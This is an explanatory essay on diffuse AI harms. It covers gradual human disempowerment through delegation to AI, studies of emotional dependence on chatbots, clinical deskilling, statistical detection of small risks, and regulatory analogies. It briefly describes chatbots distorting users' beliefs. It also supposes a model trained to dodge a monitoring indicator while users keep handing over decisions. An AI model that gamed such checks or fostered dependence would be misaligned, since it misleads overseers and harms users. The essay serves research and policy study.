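In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them. If it taxes AI profits instead and pays its citizens an income, it has less reason to listen, and the citizens depend on it. Redistribution could therefore ease the loss of wages and spending while further weakening citizens' influence over their government.

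*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them rational. No one would think to report a firm's decision to let AI choose its suppliers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the loss permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back. The paper rates influence from 0 to 1, as conceptual shorthand. If influence started at 1 and shrank by 2% a year, it would halve in about 34 years, with little change from one year to the next.

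Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, protest and change their minds. In the invented example, suppose that each year people also win back a tenth of what they have lost so far. Their influence, $I$, then settles at the level where losses and gains are equal:

$$0.02\,I = 0.1\,(1 - I), \quad \text{so } I \approx 0.83$$

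Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

His objection is a good reason to doubt any forecast of steady decline. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies profiting from AI would use their money to sway governments and public opinion. Resistance might fail for that reason, but their argument doesn't show that it would. Neither side has data to estimate the 2% or the tenth.

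### What researchers have measured

Researchers have data on emotional reliance on chatbots from a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that the heavier users were lonelier by the end, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), participants at first preferred people to AI for emotional support, but their preferences moved towards AI over the month, even though nobody had asked them to seek support from it.

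These findings come from the same experiment, so they don't confirm each other. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants largely decided how much to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group that went without it for the month.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about the 743 who dropped out.

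Other results are mixed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which frequent users were more attached to their chatbots, and attachment was associated with both greater well-being and a less clear sense of self. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. The dispute is therefore partly about what to count, since the same person's chatbot use could look like a treatment to a researcher who measures loneliness and a hazard to one who measures dependence.

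Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites a study by Qiu and colleagues as finding that the mental state of over 34.4% of participants deteriorated when they regularly talked to character-based chatbots. The participants in that study were computer simulations of users.

People can also hand over their judgment to an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and later regretted it.

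The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes only from conversations with user feedback, and the kinds of users who send it may have changed. Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so customer satisfaction would be a poor warning sign. The team usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, and it mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Two of its members, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

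It is similarly unclear which lost skills count as harms. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone with satellite navigation loses little by being unable to navigate by the stars. It matters more if a doctor becomes worse at spotting tumours. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help with colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

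If the AI caused that drop, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients, and none of those patients could tell. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

### A rise of one per cent

Imagine a product with 1.2 billion users that raises the yearly rate of a serious condition among them from 1,000 to 1,010 cases per 100,000 people. The number of extra cases each year is

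$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{10}{100{,}000} = 120{,}000$$

About 12 million users would have developed the condition anyway. For the average patient, the chance that the product caused the condition is 10 in 1,010, or about 1%, so no doctor or court could attribute a particular case to it.

A researcher could compare a group of users with a group of non-users. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

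$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the yearly risks without and with the product. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With risks of 0.0100 and 0.0101,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0199}{0.0001^2} \approx 15.6 \text{ million}$$

The developer has enough users, since 15.6 million is only 1.3% of them, but the groups would have to be almost perfectly matched. If the non-users were 1% less prone to the condition for some other reason, such as age, a harmless product would appear to cause the same 120,000 cases, and a larger sample would not correct this. The developer could avoid the problem by giving a new feature to randomly chosen users first, but it usually doesn't know which of its users fall ill.

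The total number of cases wouldn't settle the matter either. Chance alone would rarely move a yearly total of 12 million by more than about 7,000, so an extra 120,000 would stand out, but a recession or a new way of diagnosing the condition could easily cause an increase that large.

Harm is much easier to detect if it is concentrated. If all the extra cases occur among the 1% of users with the heaviest use, the rate for those 12 million people doubles to 2,000 per 100,000. A comparison then needs only about 2,300 people in each group, but researchers can find the right people only if they can measure exposure.

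### How other fields manage without events

Regulators of radiation, air pollution and medicines deal with harm they can rarely trace in any one person. They rely on a unit of exposure, an estimate of how much harm a given exposure does (the dose-response relationship), and access to data.

| | Radiation | Fine particles in air | Medicines | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Sievert | Micrograms per cubic metre | Usually milligrams a day | None agreed |
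| Estimated effect | About a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert | About 8% more deaths per 10 micrograms | Estimated separately for each drug | Mostly associations from surveys and short trials |
| Main data | Dose records; health of atomic-bomb survivors | Public monitors; death records | Prescriptions; health records | Logs held by developers |

Researchers have followed survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950 and compared cancer rates at different doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, even at doses too small to study directly. It recommends a limit of 1 millisievert a year for members of the public, not counting natural radiation and medical care. At 5% per sievert, a year at the limit adds a risk of

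$$0.001 \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

An inspector can enforce this limit without waiting for anyone to develop cancer. To set a similar limit, an AI regulator would need a unit comparable to the sievert. Hours of use are easy to record, but an hour of language practice is very different from an hour with one's only confidant. *Living with AI Companions* recorded how intensely people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed, and a unit might combine these. Estimating how harm changes with dose would be harder. A little use may help a lonely person while a great deal harms them, in which case a rule that treats harm as proportional to use would be wrong.

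Air-quality standards deal with many contributors at once. In 1993 Harvard's Six Cities study reported on about 8,000 American adults whom researchers had followed for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least. Governments set a limit for the air that everyone breathes and then decide how much each source must cut. The European Union's annual limit for fine particles will fall from 25 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre in 2030, and authorities whose air exceeds a limit must draw up a plan. (Tracing an individual death is very unusual, though in 2020 a London coroner found that air pollution had contributed to the death of a nine-year-old girl.)

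An AI equivalent of an air quality standard might limit the share of teenagers who rely mainly on chatbots for emotional support, regardless of which companies make the chatbots. A government would need its own surveys to measure that share, just as it has its own monitors to measure air pollution. It would also need an estimate of how the harm rises with that share and a way to divide any reduction among developers.

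Medicines are the closest match because they also do good. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. Merck, its maker, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 people found roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking it as among those on a placebo. In 2005, Graham and colleagues used the records of 1.4 million patients to estimate that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That range includes the 120,000 in the invented example, but rofecoxib had far fewer users.

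The US Food and Drug Administration built a monitoring system called Sentinel, in which insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the agency's queries on them and send back summary results. An AI regulator could try something similar, but somebody would have to link developers' records of heavy chatbot use to insurers' records of illness without giving either side all the data. That would need users' consent or a new law. The regulator would also need a separate dose-response estimate for each type of product, since a coding assistant and a virtual companion probably carry different risks.

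### How wide "safety" should be

People disagree about whether any of these harms belong to AI safety. Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering idea of safety as acceptable risk. Engineers traditionally concentrated on harm to health, property or the environment, and took harm to health to mean physical injury and severe psychological injury. In AI, "safety" now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as reduced emotional well-being. Fearnley and Habli call this widening "concept creep", a term from psychology, and do not say whether it is good or bad overall.

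John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the American workplace-safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination as well as injuries. Both worry that the field will take on too much and that "safety" will stop meaning anything definite. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use a list, because an inspector can't check whether a machine has made society less fair in the way they can check whether it has a guard.

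Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Small and large harms often have the same technical cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because of what was in its training text. They add that a field restricted to catastrophes or to engineering methods will turn away some work that would reduce harm.

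Catastrophes might then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on them would still come first if it reduced harm the most. This is correct in principle, but it assumes that people can compare very different projects. The experts consulted for WASH-740 gave figures for a major reactor accident that differed by a factor of 10,000. Someone choosing between research on loneliness and research on biological attacks has no better data. Defining the field narrowly avoids this comparison by deciding in advance which harms to work on, and that decision may be wrong.

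Each side also has reason to fear that companies will abuse the other's definition. Fearnley and Habli cite the concern that a developer can present ordinary improvements in its models as progress on safety if safety means many things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a developer can talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation if safety means only preventing those catastrophes.

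Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out most questions about power and legitimacy because these are not mainly about harm, but they count permanent political disempowerment as a catastrophic risk. So even with the wide definition, it is hard to say whether they would include the case of a population that stayed prosperous while slowly losing its influence.

Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, proposes that AI safety be "both expansive and specific". The field would consider many kinds of harm but keep the specialist methods that other industries have developed for physical and psychological harm. This is a reasonable compromise, because researchers can study every harm from AI while a company's safety programme lists only those its staff can define and prevent.

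### Indicators with limits

Setting a limit on an indicator can turn a diffuse harm into something close to an event, because the indicator crosses the limit on a particular date and somebody then has to respond. Kulveit and colleagues propose many indicators of human influence but leave the tipping points as a research question. The table compares three of their indicators, and two based on the studies of chatbots, with the requirements for a usable list entry.

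| Indicator | Can anyone measure it now? | Would a change point to AI? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Yes | Not by itself; trade and recessions also affect it | Legislators |
| Complexity of legislation | Roughly | No; laws were complex before AI | Legislators |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Only after agreeing what counts | Yes | Company boards and regulators |
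| Share of conversations with severe potential to disempower the user | Yes, but only the developer has the conversations | Yes | The developer |
| Heavy users' contact with other people | Yes, by survey, though many people drop out | Only with a good comparison group | The developer and regulators |

The share of worrying conversations is the most practical of these. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the true share rises from there to 1.2 in 1,000. By the same formula as before, a developer would need to check about 430,000 conversations from before the rise and the same number from after it. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million, so a large developer could notice the change quickly.

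However, the indicator measures what a conversation might lead to. A developer could improve its score by training the model to avoid whatever the rating system looks for, while users kept handing over their decisions to it. BP's injury rate similarly improved before the Texas City explosion. Someone outside the company would need to check regularly whether people in the flagged conversations had been harmed.

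False alarms are another difficulty. If a regulator checks 20 independent indicators every quarter, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Requiring the same indicator to cross its limit in two consecutive quarters reduces this to about 5%, but in the invented example, the product would cause another 30,000 cases during the extra quarter. A regulator could compromise by ordering an investigation after one bad quarter and restricting the product after two.

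*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* describes California's requirements for companion chatbots to be transparent and protect vulnerable users, which apply before anyone can prove harm. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't limit the number of referrals, and a limit would be hard to choose because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbots had become better at noticing it.

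Limits would be hardest to use against gradual disempowerment. Air-quality rules work because a government can order each polluter to cut its emissions, but no authority can do the same for the world's use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies would have strong incentives to evade restrictions, and that countries that adopted them might fall behind others. A government powerful enough to enforce the limits might also make its citizens more dependent on it.

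No one can measure whether a loss of influence is permanent before trying to reverse it, but organisations can try this on a small scale. A hospital could have its doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI every year and track the share of patients in whom they find adenomas, much as a nuclear plant tests its backup generators while the grid is still working. If the share fell below a limit set in advance, the hospital could retrain its doctors while some of them were still skilled enough to teach the others.
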